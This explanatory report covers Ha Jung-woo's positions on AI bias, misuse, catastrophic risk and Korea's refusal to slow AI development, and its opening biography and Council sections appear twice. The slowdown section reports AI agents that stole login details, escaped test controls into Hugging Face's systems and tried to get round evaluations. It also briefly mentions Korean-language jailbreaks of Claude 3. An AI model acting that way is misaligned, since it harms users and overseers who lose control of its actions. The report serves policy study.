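# Ha Jung-woo on AI safety, trustworthiness and catastrophic risk

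## Who is Ha Jung-woo, and in what roles has he spoken about AI safety?

Ha Jung-woo is a South Korean computer scientist and, since 31 August 2026, the standing vice chair of the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy ("the Council"), which coordinates the country's AI policy. He worked at Naver, a Korean technology company best known for its search engine, for the ten years before he entered government in June 2025. He is most closely associated with sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build and run itself, fitted to its own language, culture and needs. He has also talked about the dangers of AI for years, as a company executive, a presidential aide and, after a run for parliament, a minister-level official. The value of his remarks as evidence depends a good deal on which post he held when he made them.

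### From Naver to the presidential office

Ha earned his first degree at Seoul National University, worked as a software engineer at Samsung SDS from 2003 to 2006, and finished a doctorate in 2015. According to a Seoul National University speaker biography, he joined Naver Labs in March 2015, led CLOVA AI Research from January 2017 and took over Naver AI Lab in October 2020. Naver unveiled HyperCLOVA, a large language model specialising in Korean, in May 2021. The Korea Times (2025) credits Ha with leading the development and commercialisation of the company's Korean models.

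In his last Naver job, which was broader, he headed Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center and Naver's Future AI Center. He was responsible for long-term research and the company's strategy towards the global AI industry, according to SEMICON Korea's conference profile, *Jung-Woo Ha*. The profile mentions more than 40 papers at leading AI conferences in five years. Naver's research in this period included work on social bias and other safety problems in language models.

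Ha was already advising the government while he worked at Naver. The title page of his April 2024 lecture, *초거대AI가 불러온 대변화와 우리의 대응전략* (하, 2024), lists several public roles after his Naver titles. He chaired the AI and data subcommittee of the Presidential Committee on Digital Platform Government, led its task force on large AI models for the public sector, and sat on a science ministry committee on strategic technologies. These roles were advisory, but they made his move into government in 2025 less of a break than it looks. He was also already involved in public policy when he gave some of his lectures as a Naver employee.

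On 15 June 2025 President Lee Jae Myung made Ha the first senior presidential secretary for AI, a post Lee had created. The job covered the country's investments and policies for AI infrastructure, and Ha reported to the president's chief of staff for policy. Presidential secretaries in South Korea don't run ministries, but Ha could set the agenda, advise the president and push ministries to agree. He used the position to lead the Council's launch and early policy design.

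He gave up the post after ten months. In late April 2026, the leader of the governing Democratic Party persuaded him to stand in a parliamentary by-election in Busan, according to The Financial News' *Ha Jung-woo on Track to Run in Busan Buk-gu-gap* (2026). He lost on 3 June to Han Dong-hoon, a former leader of the conservative People Power Party who ran as an independent. Herald Business' *Woo Sang-ho, Kim Nam-kuk, Kim Nam-jun, Jeon Eun-su win* gives the margin as 1,392 votes and describes Ha as one of six candidates whom the president had personally chosen. With nearly all votes counted, Han had 42.98% and Ha 41.24%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Han Donghoon Clinches Busan Buk-gap With Come-from-behind Win Over Ha Jungwoo*. Ha then held no office until Lee named him to the Council at the end of August.

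### What the Council can decide

The president chairs the Council, which is responsible for coordinating government AI policy and setting its strategic direction. Ha's post as standing vice chair carries ministerial rank, according to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*. In practice he runs the meetings. 박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*, reports that Ha presided over the plenary of 6 November 2026, where about 60 people, including government and private members, considered a framework for all ministries to follow when proposing AI laws. The Council approved the framework and an expansion of its own task forces.

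On his first day at the Council, Ha explained how its role differs from that of his old office, in a question-and-answer session written up by 최 and 안 (2026), in *[일문일답] 하정우 "프론티어 AI, 우리 스스로 만들어야⋯독파모 방식도 재검토"*. He described his old office, the presidential secretary's office, as "clearly" a staff organisation that plans nationally important agendas, then coordinates and supports the ministries that carry them out. The Council, he said, is an execution organisation that brings ministers and leading private experts together to drive large projects that no single ministry could manage alone.

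Asked how the Council could get its decisions carried out, Ha named two means. The government's appraisal of ministries now includes an AI component, so a ministry that does nothing will be marked down. The Council can also review AI spending and give an opinion on it, although the planning and budget ministry still draws up the budget.

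## Who is Ha Jung-woo, and in what roles has he spoken about AI safety?

Ha Jung-woo is a South Korean computer scientist and, since 31 August 2026, the standing vice chair of the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy ("the Council"), which coordinates the country's AI policy. He worked at Naver, a Korean technology company best known for its search engine, for the ten years before he entered government in June 2025. He is most closely associated with sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build and run itself, fitted to its own language, culture and needs. He has also talked about the dangers of AI for years, as a company executive, a presidential aide and now a minister-level official, with a run for parliament in between. The value of his remarks as evidence depends a good deal on which post he held when he made them.

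### From Naver to the presidential office

Ha earned his first degree at Seoul National University, worked as a software engineer at Samsung SDS from 2003 to 2006, and finished a doctorate in 2015. According to a speaker's biography from Seoul National University, he joined Naver Labs in March 2015, led CLOVA AI Research from January 2017 and took over Naver AI Lab in October 2020. Naver unveiled HyperCLOVA, a large language model specialised in Korean, in May 2021. The Korea Times (2025) credits Ha with leading the development and commercialisation of the company's Korean models.

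In his last Naver job, which was broader, he headed Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center and Naver's Future AI Center. He was responsible for long-term research and for strategy towards the global AI industry, according to SEMICON Korea's conference profile, *Jung-Woo Ha*. The profile also mentions more than 40 papers at leading AI conferences in five years. Naver's research in this period included work on social bias and other safety problems in language models.

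Ha was already advising the government while he worked for Naver. The title page of an April 2024 lecture by 하 (2024), *초거대AI가 불러온 대변화와 우리의 대응전략*, lists his public roles after his company titles. He chaired the AI and data subcommittee of the Presidential Committee on Digital Platform Government, led a task force on large AI models for the public sector, and sat on a science ministry committee on strategic technologies. These roles were only advisory, but they make his move into government in 2025 less abrupt.

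On 15 June 2025 President Lee Jae Myung made Ha the first senior presidential secretary for AI, a new post. The job covered the country's investments and policies for AI infrastructure, and Ha reported to the president's chief of staff for policy. He did not run a ministry, but he could plan, advise and push ministries towards agreement. 최 and 안 (2026), in *[현장] 하정우 "미토스 이후 AI 안보 중요성 더 커져"*, credit him with leading the Council's launch and early policy design.

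He gave up the post after ten months. In late April 2026, the leader of the governing Democratic Party persuaded him to stand in a parliamentary by-election in Busan, according to The Financial News' *Ha Jung-woo on Track to Run in Busan Buk-gu-gap* (2026). He lost on 3 June to Han Dong-hoon, a former leader of the conservative People Power Party who ran as an independent. The margin was 1,392 votes, according to Herald Business' *Woo Sang-ho, Kim Nam-kuk, Kim Nam-jun, Jeon Eun-su win*, which counts Ha among six candidates the president personally chose. Ha returned to government four months after leaving it.

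### What the Council can decide

The president chairs the Council, whose mandate is to coordinate government AI policy and set its strategic direction. The standing vice chair holds ministerial rank (The Korea Times, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*) and can preside in the president's place. Ha did so at the plenary on 6 November 2026. There, the Council approved a framework for all ministries to follow when they propose AI laws and set up seven task forces of its own (박, 2026, *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*).

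On his first day, Ha described his old office, the presidential secretary's office, as "clearly" a staff organisation, in a question-and-answer session reported by 최 and 안 (2026), in *[일문일답] 하정우 "프론티어 AI, 우리 스스로 만들어야⋯독파모 방식도 재검토"*. He said it plans nationally important agendas, then coordinates and supports the ministries that carry them out. He called his new office, the Council, an execution organisation. Ministers and leading private experts sit on it together, and it is meant to drive large projects that no single ministry could manage alone.

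"Execution" overstates the Council's power. When a reporter asked what means the Council had to get its way, Ha named two. The government's performance evaluation of ministries now covers their work on AI, and the Council can review AI spending and give an opinion on it, although the planning and budget ministry keeps the power to draw up the budget. Neither lets him give a ministry an order. In the same session, he said the science ministry was in charge of executing the national foundation model project, which supports Korean teams building their own large models. A week later, he assigned "actual execution" to companies and the provision of laws, institutions and money to the government (안, 2026, *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"*).

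Ha shares responsibility for AI policy with two other officials. Bae Kyung-hoon, a former head of LG AI Research, is deputy prime minister and minister of science and ICT. His ministry runs the large programmes, and as co-vice chair he kept the Council running while Ha's seat was vacant. Lee Hae-min, who once worked at Google and then promoted AI legislation as a member of parliament, took over Ha's former job in the presidential office. 장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*, expected Lee to handle coordination, Ha long-term strategy and Bae execution, a clearer division than the one Ha described. 장 also warned that unclear boundaries could lead several bodies to review the same project.

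On safety policy, Ha can therefore set a direction, but others mostly have to carry it out. The AI Safety Institute, Korea's public body for evaluating AI risks, is part of the research institute ETRI, not the Council. According to the summary of his inaugural address in 안 (2026), *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "AI 3대 강국 위해 국가 역량 총결집"*, Ha set three main aims, none of them safety: making Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, spreading AI through industry and public services, and giving every citizen a share of the benefits. At the press conference afterwards, he spoke of risk as a matter of national security.

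### Sovereign AI

Bizhankook's June 2025 profile, *Naver Cloud Center Head Ha Jung-woo Appointed as Senior Presidential Secretary*, describes sovereign AI as the independent development and operation of AI that reflects a nation's language, culture, institutions and values. It does not require a country to invent everything at home. According to the profile, Ha thinks it matters more to catch up quickly with existing techniques and turn them into services that people use.

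His 2024 slides describe the reasoning as a feedback loop. A model trained mostly on English-language data takes on the outlook of that culture. Korean users then repeatedly see its slanted output; his example is a model that labels the sea east of Korea the Sea of Japan instead of the East Sea. Those users write new text, which becomes training data and deepens the slant. The slides present sovereign AI as a way to prevent cultural dependence on top of technological and economic dependence, and to keep the world's AI diverse.

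In office he has relied on a different argument for sovereign AI. At his press conference on 31 August 2026, he pointed to a US export control in June on Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, and said Korea needed to be able to build competitive AI in case it lost access to the best foreign models. Unlike his 2024 complaint about what foreign models say to Koreans, this argument is not about the quality of AI systems, so his support for sovereign AI does not by itself show how much weight he gives to safety.

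### Trustworthiness, misuse and catastrophe

People often describe Ha as caring more about trustworthiness, bias and misuse than about existential risk. Testing that description requires distinguishing some terms that people confuse in Korean debate.

Trustworthiness covers the qualities that let people rely on an AI system, such as accuracy, fairness, security and transparency. A chatbot that invents a court ruling is untrustworthy even if nobody meant any harm. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example through a deepfake, a voice-phishing call or an attack on a hospital's network. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm from AI, and existential risk is the extreme case, where the harm is human extinction or permanent ruin. Much of the worry about catastrophe concerns loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

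In *AI 안전의 개념과 범위*, a policy paper with two authors from the AI Safety Institute, 유, 노 and 조 complain that Korean speakers mix terms such as "safety" and "trustworthiness" in different ways. They treat trustworthiness as the widest concept, which includes safety. Safety in the narrow sense means a technically sound system (fair, explainable, robust and transparent), and in the broad sense also covers misuse, social side effects and the duties of the companies involved. They list loss of control as a malfunction, alongside bias and product faults, and have no separate category for catastrophe. A Korean official who promises "AI safety" could therefore mean almost any of these things.

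The Korean terms can also cause confusion. *Sinroeseong* (신뢰성) is the usual word for trustworthiness, but some writers also use it for plain reliability. *Anjeon* (안전) means safety and *anbo* (안보) means national security. Ha used *anbo* when he said on 31 August that recent AI models had raised the stakes.

Misuse and catastrophe can also overlap, since misuse is a cause of harm and catastrophe is a size of harm, and the popular description of Ha overlooks this. On his 2024 slide about threats from generative AI, the column for deliberate misuse starts with fake news and ends with new toxic chemicals and weapons of mass destruction. Worrying about that last item means worrying about both misuse and catastrophe. The slide also has a column headed "out of control", but its entries are mostly about how easily anyone can retrain a model, how hard that is to police, and what happens when people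 depend on AI too much. None of them describes a system that resists correction. Finding out which risks Ha has in mind therefore requires looking at the examples he gives, because counting how often he uses a given word will not show it.

### What the record consists of

Ha's public record consists of press conferences, lectures, a video address, books and co-authored papers, mostly in Korean. Much of what he has said in office survives as quotations selected by reporters. English versions are a further step removed from his words, and Bizhankook's is a machine translation. The papers are the most carefully written of these sources, but because they have several authors, they are better evidence of what a team studied than of what Ha himself thinks most urgent.

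The record also depends on what interests reporters. The published account of his session on 31 August has eight questions, on topics such as export controls, budgets, data centres and copyright. Nobody asked about loss of control, so his not mentioning it there is only weak evidence of his views on it.

When he spoke as a Naver executive, Ha had both technical knowledge and a commercial interest. Sovereign AI was a product for Naver as well as a principle. Fortune's *Choi Soo-yeon*, a profile of Naver's chief executive, calls it the company's "next big idea". The slide deck for the 2024 lecture warns of cultural dependence, but it also presents Naver's AI services to business customers, and its slide on threats concludes that lacking AI competitiveness is the greatest threat of all. He may well believe this, but a seller of Korean AI would also be expected to say it.

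He kept to this claim after leaving Naver, but that is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because the government he joined wants a strong AI industry as much as Naver does. Remarks that go against his employer's interest are stronger evidence. For instance, on his first day at the Council, he said the government should reconsider whether the national foundation model project was still the right approach.

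An official's statements can commit a government, unlike an executive's, but they may express the government's position rather than his own. Candidates' promises deserve the least weight. The Financial News' *Ha Jung-woo* (2026) reported in May that he would make Busan's Buk District the country's "No. 1 AI Hub", a promise he thought would win votes there.

On 1 October 2026 the Council held a seminar on the slowdown proposal, the call by heads of leading AI companies to slow the most capable AI so that safety work could catch up. Ha sent a video address. In 서 (2026), *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"...'속도조절'은 후순위*, Kim Sung-hoon, chief executive of the AI company Upstage, wants Korea to acquire the technology first and consider slowing later. The headline puts Ha's name beside the view that slowing down comes second, but in the sentence quoted from him he says only that safe frontier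 AI capability is a necessity. According to 김 (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 "AI 속도 늦추기보다 개발·평가 역량 함께 키워야"*, Ha wanted Korea to build up development and safety together, which differs from Kim Sung-hoon's position.

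## Which AI risks does he stress, and what has he said about catastrophe?

At Naver, Ha's safety work was mostly about language models that give biased or harmful answers in Korean. Since returning to government in August 2026, he has put more weight on hacking and national security. His statements from before September 2026 on extinction, superintelligence or loss of control are harder to find and much less detailed. The clearest document on catastrophe from his time at Naver is a company framework that lists no author, though he ran the unit at the first level of its governance.

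### Bias and harmful answers

In May 2023, researchers at Naver and several universities released two Korean-language safety datasets, KoSBi and SQuARe. Ha co-authored both papers and was one of the three contacts for each. The tested models are long out of date, so the results are only of historical interest, but the papers give a good idea of what his lab meant by safety.

*KoSBi* deals with prejudice against social groups, which differs from country to country. In that paper, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) note that hate speech in the United States often targets African Americans and Jewish people, while common targets in South Korea are feminists and Korean Chinese. They listed 72 groups in 15 categories, some of which matter more in Korea than elsewhere, such as home region or marital status.

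The team then had HyperCLOVA, Naver's own model, write a short context about each group and sentences to follow it. About 200 crowd workers labelled the results as safe or unsafe. They had to judge each sentence together with its context, because a sentence like "Yes, that is true" becomes harmful when it follows a claim that some group is lazy. The dataset has 34,214 pairs, and workers marked nearly half of the sentences unsafe.

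To test whether the data was useful, the researchers trained a classifier on it. They then had OpenAI's GPT-3 and two sizes of HyperCLOVA each write eight continuations of a context, and kept the one the classifier rated safest for each model. Human judges found that the share of unsafe sentences fell by 16.47 percentage points on average.

*SQuARe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) covers a less obvious problem, where a user means no harm and the model still answers badly. It distinguishes questions on divisive issues, questions with a clear ethical answer, and requests for predictions, such as whether to invest in Samsung. An acceptable answer has to be harmless without dodging the question. On Samsung, the model might answer that share prices are hard to predict and an investor should be careful.

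To base the questions on real Korean controversies, the team collected 18,566 headlines and petition titles. They used HyperCLOVA to turn these into questions and answers, then paid 258 crowd workers to check and label the output over three rounds. That produced about 49,000 sensitive questions, 42,000 acceptable answers and 46,000 unacceptable ones. The same best-of-eight method reduced the share of unacceptable answers from 45.1% to 20.8% for HyperCLOVA and from 22.4% to 7.8% for GPT-3.

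These improvements are large, but they were measured against an unreliable standard. Annotators' agreement on whether an answer was acceptable was only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier matched the human labels about three-quarters of the time. Some of this inconsistency is unavoidable, because people disagree about what counts as a fair answer to a divisive question.

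Naver continued the work in its next model. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) describes ethics principles for the model, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) and the collection of safety data. One of its risk categories, harmful content, covers advice on crime, violence, sexual material and child safety. The report also includes a commitment to reassess the risks whenever the model learns new tasks.

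### Do foreign models handle Korea badly?

Ha has used this kind of work to argue that safety depends on local knowledge. In a May 2024 interview, The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Participates in UN AI Advisory Group Report*, he named age, region and feminism as very sensitive issues in Korea and race as the sensitive one in the United States. In his April 2024 slides, he also pointed to Korean-language jailbreaks of Anthropic's Claude 3, which get round the model's safeguards.

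The two papers support part of that argument. Foreign safety data doesn't carry over well to Korea, and earlier Korean data was also a poor substitute. Classifiers trained on existing Korean hate-speech collections did little better than guessing when Lee, Hong and colleagues tested them on KoSBi, which contains more implied prejudice and fewer open insults.

The papers do not show that a Korean model is safer. Before filtering, GPT-3 gave about half as many unacceptable answers as HyperCLOVA. In KoSBi's automatic test, GPT-3's first attempt was safe 80.9% of the time, against 64.7% for the largest HyperCLOVA. The comparison is uneven because OpenAI had trained that version of GPT-3 on human feedback and Naver had not yet done the same for HyperCLOVA. Training method seems to have mattered more here than the developer's nationality.

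HyperCLOVA did better than GPT-3 on language. Judges found that 89.6% of the largest HyperCLOVA model's sentences fitted their context, compared with 71.6% of GPT-3's. But the filter also improved GPT-3, and the team published the data. The papers therefore provide strong support for Korean safety data but much weaker support for a Korean-owned model. Ha's example of the East Sea appearing as the Sea of Japan concerns national viewpoint, which the papers don't measure.

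### Misuse and the Mythos shock

Ha was worried about misuse well before 2026. In the May 2024 interview, he recalled that before releasing HyperCLOVA, Naver already saw it as an "extremely powerful double-edged sword" and set up a red team to prevent dangerous uses. His slides from that spring listed fake social media accounts and deception in the same column as weapons of mass destruction.

By the time he took up his post at the Council, hacking had become the pressing example. On 31 August 2026 he told reporters that AI's direct connection with national security had become more important since "the Mythos incident". Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, had found a software flaw that people had missed for 27 years. According to 최 and 안, security specialists feared that AI could improve at hacking fast enough to make existing defences useless.

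The fear makes sense because defenders rely on skilled attackers being scarce. Old software has many flaws that nobody has had the time or skill to find, and a model that makes them easier to find removes some of that protection. Anthropic considered the danger serious enough to restrict Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026.

The Council's special committee on security has followed developments since Mythos became public. As part of its response, the Council is working on a trial of a scheme for using AI to find software flaws, report them and get them fixed, and it wants to make the scheme permanent. Such schemes usually give outsiders a lawful way to report a flaw and give the software's maker time to fix it before the details become public. The Council was already pursuing the scheme when Ha arrived, so it reflects the government's priorities at least as much as his own.

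The June export control on Mythos 5 gave Ha a second reason to talk about security. His remarks about AI and national security can therefore refer either to what such models can do or to losing access to them.

A few weeks earlier, on 21 July 2026, while he held no office, Ha spoke about risk in a lecture to staff of the Jogye Order, Korea's largest Buddhist order. The Asia Business Daily's *Ha Jungwoo* quotes him as wanting generative AI to be designed and used to relieve human suffering, "just like compassion". He used dependent arising, the doctrine that nothing comes about from a single cause, to explain that AI output depends on data, design and user input together. He cited impermanence as a reason to keep updating and checking a system's output, and karma as a reason people must answer for the data they choose, the systems they design and the results of using them.

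He also said that the key question was what data an AI is trained on and how people use it, rather than whether the technology is good or evil. This view places responsibility on people, which suits bias and misuse better than it suits a system that pursues something its makers never intended, though "design" is broad enough to include that failure. Much of the lecture was about data centres and industrial strategy, and a talk to a religious order is unlikely to contain a full theory of AI risk.

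### What he has said about catastrophe

In Ha's 2024 slides, the entry closest to the technical worry behind loss of control is "Alignment in Planning", with a note in Korean about problems that arise in the process of solving a problem. It appears in the column on technical limits, next to hallucination and bias, and the column headed "out of control" has no similar entry. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what people want. A system that plans its own steps could reach its given goal by means that nobody wanted, and researchers who fear loss of control often start from that possibility. Ha gives it one line and does not say how bad the result could be.

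When he spoke publicly about control, he often didn't mean control over AI itself. At a business forum on 17 May 2023, he warned that technological dependence on companies like Microsoft and Google would make them hard to manage "even at the national level" (The Asia Business Daily, 2023). His concern there was about a country losing control over foreign companies.

In their book *AI War 2.0*, published on 30 June 2025, Ha and the technology analyst Han Sang-gi call for a National Superintelligence Research Institute where top experts would work only on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The proposal implies that Korea should try to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Korea Economic Daily's *AI Chief Secretary Ha Jung-woo stresses in his book* covers the book's proposals on ministries,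 chips and defence and mentions no passage on catastrophic risk, but the article is about policy proposals, so it is weak evidence of what the rest of the book contains.

Naver itself was far more explicit. Its *AI Safety Framework*, published on 17 June 2024, names two main risks, loss of control and misuse. It defines the first as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species" and distinguishes this from the effects of present-day automation. Its first example of misuse is biochemical weapons. It gives much less attention to bias, which Ha's lab had focused on the year before, and treats it mainly as a subject for local datasets and tests.

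The framework handles the two risks differently:

| | Loss of control | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | Every three months for frontier models, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | The system's purpose and its need for safeguards, over its whole life |
| How Naver judges it | A scale that uses training compute as a rough sign of capability | A grid that separates general from special uses and low from high need for safeguards |
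| What follows | Continued checks for signs of alarm | Monitoring, access for authorised users only, delay, or no deployment |

Naver's policy is stronger on misuse than on loss of control, because its misuse section specifies when staff should hold a system back. For loss of control, Naver set a timetable for testing but didn't say which test result would stop a model. The amount of compute can indicate when a model should be re-examined, but not whether people could still correct it.

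Ha probably had some part in the framework, since it gave his own unit, the Future AI Center, a role in safety decisions. Teams first discuss a system's risks with the center, and a working group then decides what to take to the board. Naver had set up the center on 1 January 2024 to work on AI safety and ethics policy, reporting directly to the chief executive. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*, Ha led it, with a team of about 100.

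That is not enough to treat the framework's words as Ha's. Naver's press release on it quotes the chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, but not Ha. A biography for his November 2025 Stanford talk, US-Asia Technology Management Center's *Toward Asia's AI Capital* (2025), credits him with a "HyperCLOVA X Safety Framework", which may be the same document under another name. A month before publishing the framework, Naver had joined other AI companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which included a promise to publish a framework for severe risks. Naver would therefore have written about such risks whatever its head of AI safety thought.

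Naver's leaders also described safety in a way that suited the business. In May 2024 the company's founder, Lee Haejin, presented a variety of AI models that respect different cultures as a fundamental part of AI safety, according to *Lee Haejin, NAVER GIO, Highlights Importance of Diverse AI Models* (Naver, 2024). Ha's published comment that year was similar. In a press release of 6 December, *NAVER Shares AI Safety Policy Case at UN* (Naver, 2024), he credited the company's standing in AI safety to its command of the technology and to "specific and realistic safety policies", and did not mention disempowerment. Naver has since revised the framework. In July 2026, a year after Ha left the company, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework* (Lee, 2026) described a version that widens the scope to services and users.

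The common description of Ha therefore fits what he chose to talk about at Naver, with the large exception of weapons. None of these statements denies the risk of loss of control, and he led the center responsible for checking for it, so they don't show that he thinks it is impossible or unimportant.

### Was his emphasis typical in Korea?

For the views of other Korean specialists, *AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행(practice)에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교* (정, 2024), a survey from the end of 2024 by the research institute ETRI, asked 96 Korean experts about AGI and compared their views on safety practices with those of foreign experts.

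AGI got 10.4% of the Koreans' votes for the greatest threat to human survival, far behind climate change with 51.0% and nuclear war with 27.1%. Nearly half expected more benefit than risk from AGI. But when they gave reasons why AGI might be dangerous, loss of control came first with 20.7% of answers, followed by disinformation with 13.5%. Bias and poor representation got 6.0%. Loss of control was therefore a familiar worry among Korean experts, and Ha's emphasis on bias was not simply the Korean view. The experts may still have thought bias important in the chatbots of the day, since the question was only about AGI.

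His enthusiasm for development was more typical. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), Korean experts were much cooler than foreign ones towards measures that might hold developers back:

| Practice | Korean experts | Foreign experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities | 1.66 | 1.88 |
| Pause training if dangerous capabilities appear | 0.98 | 1.61 |
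| Put a substantial share of staff on safety | 0.33 | 1.69 |
| Increase the scale of training only gradually | −0.17 | 1.16 |
| Do not release models far more capable than existing ones | −0.69 | 0.64 |

Korean AI developers also supported safety practices less strongly than Korean researchers in law and institutions, averaging 0.83 against 1.23. Abroad, people at the leading AI companies averaged 1.54, the highest of any group. A Korean developer who favoured testing and disliked limits on progress was therefore not unusual in 2024.

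### Should present harms come first?

The best argument for Ha's emphasis on present harms at Naver is that people can check whether the work succeeds. The SQuARe team could count bad answers, try a remedy and count again. Nobody can test work on human extinction this way, and a safety team without feedback may spend years on the wrong problem. Present harms also have victims now, and existing laws and regulators could help them. *인류 파멸이 정녕 걱정되면 당신들 AI 권력부터 나눠라* (Hankyoreh 21, 2026) adds the political argument that AI leaders who warn of ruin should share their power, and that governments should start with the controls they already have.

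Some people go further and dismiss the fear of catastrophe. In *Hinton "Will Take Away Human Control" vs Kaplan "SF Fantasy"* (The Asia Business Daily, January 2024), Jerry Kaplan of Stanford called it science fiction to imagine an AI suddenly deciding to kill people. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that AI does not run amok. The case for working on present harms doesn't need either claim, only that a team has limited time and knows better how to reduce those harms than how to prevent a catastrophe.

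The reply is that the job has changed. 정 (2026), in *통제 이탈·자기개선까지…AI 위협 고도화에 빅테크도 '브레이크'*, writes that early generative AI raised worries about hallucination, bias and deepfakes, whereas AI agents can turn a mistake into an action. Self-improving AI could also leave people unable to understand or control it. In September, 김 (2026), in *"AI 지능 폭발 통제 못하면 인류 멸망" vs "AI는 폭주 안한다"*, reported on a joint paper by 22 AI researchers. They warned of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and included human extinction among the extreme outcomes. If that is possible, waiting for measurable harm is a bad plan, because the first clear measurement could come too late to act on.

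The reply seems stronger in 2026 than it would have in 2023, when the systems Ha's lab studied mostly produced text. How much it counts against his priorities depends on whether work on present harms also helps with the larger ones. Choosing the safest of eight answers offers little protection against an agent that is already acting on someone's computer. Finding and repairing software flaws is more useful, because criminals, foreign states and runaway AI systems can't exploit a flaw that has been repaired.

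## Why does he say Korea should not slow its AI development?

Ha's two main reasons are that a country that can't build strong AI will have little say over the rules for it, and that it may one day lose access to the best foreign models. He was already making the point about access in July 2026, two months before the slowdown proposal. He made the point about rules on 1 October, in his response to that proposal.

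### The slowdown proposal and the Korean reply

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the slowdown in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Lee Sung-yeop, a professor at Korea University, writes in ETNews' *[ET시론]AI 속도조절의 필요성과 실현가능성* (2026) that Amodei did so because AI was beginning to speed up AI research itself, and because AI agents had attacked computer systems without being told to and had tried to get round evaluations.

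Lee also describes two incidents that added to the alarm. In May, agents in an OpenAI security test stole login details from users of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and got into their accounts. In July, several agents escaped the controls of a test environment and entered Hugging Face's own systems without permission.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the essay's main argument. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed or doubted a coordinated slowdown. Microsoft did not address speed but proposed a code of conduct requiring AI to obey when people correct it or shut it down.

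The Korean government's first answer came from Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, not Ha. In a social media post on 16 September, reported by 안, Bae wrote that Korea had no room to slow down. He called for "speed responsibility", which meant developing and applying AI fast and building safeguards equally fast. He accepted that high-impact AI could bring risks that are hard to predict, but he thought slowing down was a very different matter for a country that was still catching up and had new markets to create than for a country in the lead. He also promised to continue the national foundation model project and to prepare a further project for frontier models.

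A day later, 김 (2026), in *[AI 속도 논쟁③] "200㎞ 달려도 도로에선 100㎞"…한국 AI, 어디서 브레이크 걸까*, described another option with support in Korea. Research would continue at full speed, and safeguards would tighten once a model reached the market and began acting on people's behalf. The headline compares this to a car that can do 200 km/h but keeps to 100 on the road. Tightening safeguards only at release would have been too late to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, because they did so during a test.

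### Ha's argument on 1 October

At its seminar on the slowdown proposal, the Council presented "speed responsibility" as its own position, according to 김 (2026), in *국가AI전략위, AI 개발 속도 논의…'속도 책임론' 강조*. About 70 people from the Council, ministries and public research bodies attended. 박 (2026), in *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*, reports that the Council wanted work on verification and control to speed up even more.

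Put together from the press accounts, Ha's own argument runs as follows:

1. Progress in AI has increased the risk. He called this a fact.
2. Korea therefore needs safeguards and ways to evaluate models, and should build them while it develops AI.
3. Korea should be able to take the initiative in speaking about safety and rules. To do that, he said, "we must be able to build well", and Korea must have the power to influence others.
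4. Korea therefore has to acquire safe frontier AI, which he called a necessity and not a choice.

Amodei could agree with the first half of this argument. It becomes a case against slowing down only with the claim about having a voice. Without that claim, growing risk is at least as good a reason to slow down as to build safeguards.

Ha had goals besides safety. He said Korea needed safe frontier AI to become one of the top three AI powers and to hold a place in the global supply chain that no other country could fill. Anyone who shares those goals has a reason to keep developing AI even if the claim about safety rules is wrong.

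Ha's quoted words are milder than some of the coverage. 김 describes him as cautious about slowing Korean frontier development, but this is the reporter's summary. The flat "no slowdown" in 박's headline is attributed to the Council. In his direct quotes, Ha talks about what Korea should build and does not say that other countries or companies would be wrong to slow down.

### How he differs from Kim Sung-hoon

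Kim Sung-hoon, the Upstage chief executive, took a harder line at the same seminar. He said AI was moving past superintelligence towards systems that evolve by themselves, and that slowing down in Korea would lock in the gap with the big foreign companies. As 서 quotes him, he wants Korea to acquire self-evolving AI first and slow down later, and he counts preparing safeguards as part of slowing down.

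Kim would have Korea acquire AI that improves AI before deciding how to restrain it. That order is hard to defend on safety grounds, because such AI is one of the two developments that led Amodei to call for a slowdown. Ha instead wants capability and safety to grow together.

The coverage blurred the two positions. 서's headline made Ha sound like Kim. In 김's report on the seminar, Kim wants to prepare safeguards while acquiring self-evolving AI, which sounds like Ha's position. Kim's direct quotation is better evidence of what he thinks than a reporter's paraphrase.

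In practice the two men may disagree less than their words suggest. If capability and safety have to advance together, then development must wait whenever safety falls behind. Ha has not said that it should, or who would decide. Without such a rule, a country that intends to do both can easily end up putting capability first, because customers and rivals push companies to build, and there is much less pressure to evaluate. Korea has very few people evaluating AI for safety, so this could happen there soon.

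### The fear of losing access

Ha's other argument starts from the June 2026 export control on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The US government lifted it after 18 days. On 18 July, while he held no office, Ha told a business forum on Jeju island that governments were starting to manage AI as a national strategic asset, as they had nuclear weapons. He expected powerful AI to be subject to export controls and said a country needed at least one outstanding AI of its own to cope with them, according to The Financial News.

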